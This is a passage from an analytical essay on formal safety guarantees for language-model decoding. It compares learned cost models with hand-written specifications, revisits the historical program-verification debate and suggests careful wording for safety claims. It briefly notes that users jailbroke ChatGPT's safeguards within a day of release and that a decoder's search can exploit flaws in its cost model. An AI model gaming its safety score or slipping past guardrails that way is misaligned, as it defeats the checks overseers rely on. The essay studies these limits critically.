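Another objection is that the word "guarantee" encourages readers to forget the conditions it depends on. Dickson accuses the framework's advocates of promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may include probabilities of harm, and Ammann says that the approach doesn't promise "100% safety". They are right about the 2024 paper, but their replies only address how high the failure rate is, and a bound of 1 per cent depends on the model just as much as a bound of zero.

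The last objection is that researchers could spend their effort better. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to work directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. This is persuasive for learned specifications, because a computer can easily check the score of every output, but people have to spend time finding out whether low-scoring outputs are harmful. An hour spent labelling outputs is therefore likely to reduce risk more than an hour spent proving something about their scores.

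Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is inadequate. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. But a proof about a guardrail's score would not have stopped any jailbreak that the guardrail missed. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect verification to take less work as developers reuse a good specification for each new system. A learned specification loses much of this advantage, since developers have to measure its errors again whenever they change the decoder.

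Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be part of a portfolio of methods, so the two sides are closer than the talk's title suggests. They differ mainly over how much to invest in it and how strongly to state its results.

### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists had much of this argument decades earlier, about proofs that a program meets a formal specification. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that such proofs could not earn people's confidence. In mathematics, a proof becomes credible through a social process, as colleagues discuss it, referees read it and other mathematicians reuse the theorem. Errors can survive even this process, as when Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo, Lipton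 and Perlis thought nobody would ever read program verifications, because they are long and shallow.

De Millo and colleagues also made a logical objection that doesn't depend on readers. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step. A programmer who receives the message "VERIFIED" therefore still doesn't know how safe or dependable the program is. De Millo and colleagues feared that such messages would make designers careless. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.

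The journal printed readers' replies in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Pomerantz, Glazer and others, 1979). Joshua Turner wrote that a verifier could only compare one encoding of a requirement with another, not with what the people who asked for the system intended. Richard Hill thought that avoiding wrong specifications was much more urgent than proving that programs met them. He cited a survey of 69 organizations that spent 48 per cent of their staff hours on maintaining and enhancing software, with 40 per cent of those hours going to enhancements for users and 17 per cent to emergency fixes and routine debugging. These figures support his view only loosely, since users also ask for enhancements when their needs change.

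Leslie Lamport defended proof in his *Letter to the Editor*. He wrote that a theorem either follows from its axioms or it doesn't, and he compared programmers who could only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could only test a theorem on diagrams. In a later note on the letter, he credited De Millo and colleagues with some excellent observations but objected that they had compared sensible engineering with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

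In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith describes a false alarm caused by a wrong model. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had detected the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. A proof that the program met its specification would probably not have exposed the omission, because the specification would have come from the same model. Smith distinguishes a program's relation to its model, which proofs address, from the model's relation to the world, for which he said there was no theory.

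In a smaller example, a specification requires two numbers, A and B, whose product is C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. If the programmer rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14. A decoder's search can similarly exploit flaws in a cost model, but when that model is a neural network, nobody can fix it by adding a clause. Smith thought that attempting a proof was still useful because it forces people to spell out their model and often uncovers bugs.

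The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (1988), arguing that deductive proof applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but can never guarantee how a program will perform on a physical machine. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) recounts the angry response. Some critics replied that physical logic gates behave so much like their mathematical counterparts that the difference is negligible.

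Barwise answers that these theorems concern a mathematical model. He calls it the Fallacy of Identification to treat a model as identical to the thing it models. People usually cannot prove that a model fits, but they can have good evidence that it does. The evidence for models of computers is better than most because people built the machines and understand them.

By that standard, verified software rests on a model that fits much better than the one behind certified decoding, though the proofs can be equally rigorous. Engineers have excellent evidence that a gate computes the logical operation they designed it for. The evidence that a low harm score means a harmless answer is much weaker, given the miss rates that Liu and colleagues measured.

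### What cheaper proofs change

De Millo and colleagues predicted that an automatic verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a complex real-life program. This prediction was too pessimistic about deduction. Ammann points to seL4, a fully verified microkernel (the core of an operating system), although such verification took a great deal of labour. Ammann also reported that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures and produced versions of the proofs that a computer could check.

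Machine checking also addresses the complaint that nobody reads verifications, because people don't have to read a proof that a machine has checked. They have to trust the checking program, which Dalrymple and colleagues say can be a few hundred lines long, and understand the statement it has checked.

This would help with some of the decoding methods. If Kang and colleagues had formalized their theorem about C-SafeGen's output distribution, the checker would have rejected the faulty sum in its proof. If proofs took less effort, researchers might also be able to prove results about the search that InferenceGuard runs instead of an ideal policy. But a machine-checked version of InferenceGuard's almost-sure theorem would still hold for a cost model that always returns zero. People would have to understand the cost model to know what the theorem means for harm, and a faster prover doesn't help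 them understand it.

Researchers might try to prove something about the cost model itself. Hatfield-Dodds considers this intractable, because even a small language model has billions of parameters and its rounded arithmetic doesn't behave like arithmetic on real numbers. Better provers could help, but the proof would still need a standard for what the cost model should output, and that standard would come from human labels.

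AI could also help people improve the premises. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose and criticize specifications, and to find cases where two of them disagree. If the specifications are cost models, such a case would be an answer that one scores as safe and the other as harmful. A person would still have to decide which score was right, and the comparison would miss errors that both models share. But it could direct annotators to the answers where their labels are most useful.

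### Specifications that need no learned model

Some specifications for text don't need a cost model. A decoder can block any token that would complete a string on a banned list, and a type checker can show that a generated program never applies an operation to the wrong kind of data. In these cases, the proof covers exactly the property that the developers wrote down.

| Hand-written specification | What a proof can establish | What it leaves out |
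|---|---|---|
| Banned strings | No output contains a listed string | Paraphrases, misspellings and translations |
| Type safety | The program never misuses a type of data | A well-typed program that deletes the wrong files |
| Equivalence of translated code | The new program behaves like the old one | Faults in the old program |
| A maximum dose for each drug | No dose exceeds the maximum | Patients who need a lower maximum |

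A list of banned strings is a very crude guardrail. If it bans "take 50 tablets", it allows "take fifty tablets" and blocks "never take 50 tablets". Blocking a string can also make its paraphrases more likely, because the decoder redistributes the probability among the remaining tokens. But anyone can read the list and predict its errors, which nobody can do with a cost model.

In the equivalence example, Dalrymple and colleagues propose using language models to translate code, with a proof that the new program behaves like the original. They also require the new code to be free of specified classes of security flaws. This specification can be demanding without defining harm, because the new program's behavior is compared with the old program's.

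Developers can make more properties of this kind available by restricting what the system may output. Suppose that a prescribing assistant fills in a form with a drug, a dose and a frequency, and a program checks each entry against a table. A pharmacist can review the table line by line, which nobody can do for every paragraph the assistant might write. The table can also account for the patient's weight and other medicines if the system has reliable records of them. However, the assistant can't use the form to answer a frightened patient's question. If it also writes free text, developers can prove the dose limit for the form and use a learned guardrail for the text, but the proof doesn't cover the text.

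Dalrymple and colleagues note that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can write down exactly what it means to recognize one in an image. The spending limit for Pandya and colleagues' shopping agent is a similar specification, but general conversation rarely has an outcome that can be specified this way.

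### How to word a guarantee

A proof that bounds a learned score is a guarantee about that score. It supports a claim about safety only when combined with evidence of how often low-scoring outputs are harmful. The wording should distinguish the guarantee from the safety claim, as Smith did for software when he suggested replacing "correctness" with "relative consistency". Ji and colleagues partly did this when they revised InferenceGuard's abstract to name the cost model as a condition.

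The table gives fuller wordings, using figures from the earlier examples.

| Basis of the claim | Too broad | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure theorem | "Responses are safe with probability one." | "An optimal decoder keeps the cost model's total score within 10 with probability one. The search we run exceeded 10 on 9 per cent of test prompts." |
| Guardrail scores on 500 outputs, all with zero risk | "At most 0.6 per cent of outputs are unsafe." | "With 95 per cent confidence, this guardrail's average risk score is at most 0.6 per cent on prompts like those we sampled." |
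| Human labels on 500 outputs, none harmful | "At most 0.6 per cent of outputs cause harm." | "With 95 per cent confidence, annotators using our rule would call at most 0.6 per cent of this decoder's outputs harmful, on prompts like those we sampled." |

Developers should also publish the version of the cost model, the labelling rule and the decoder's settings, because a change to any of them can invalidate the claim. For each assumption, they could describe an observation that would refute it, such as a harmful answer with a low score. If they have measured the cost model's miss rate on the decoder's outputs, they should report it next to the guarantee. If they haven't, they should state that the rate is unknown, since readers may otherwise assume it is close to zero.
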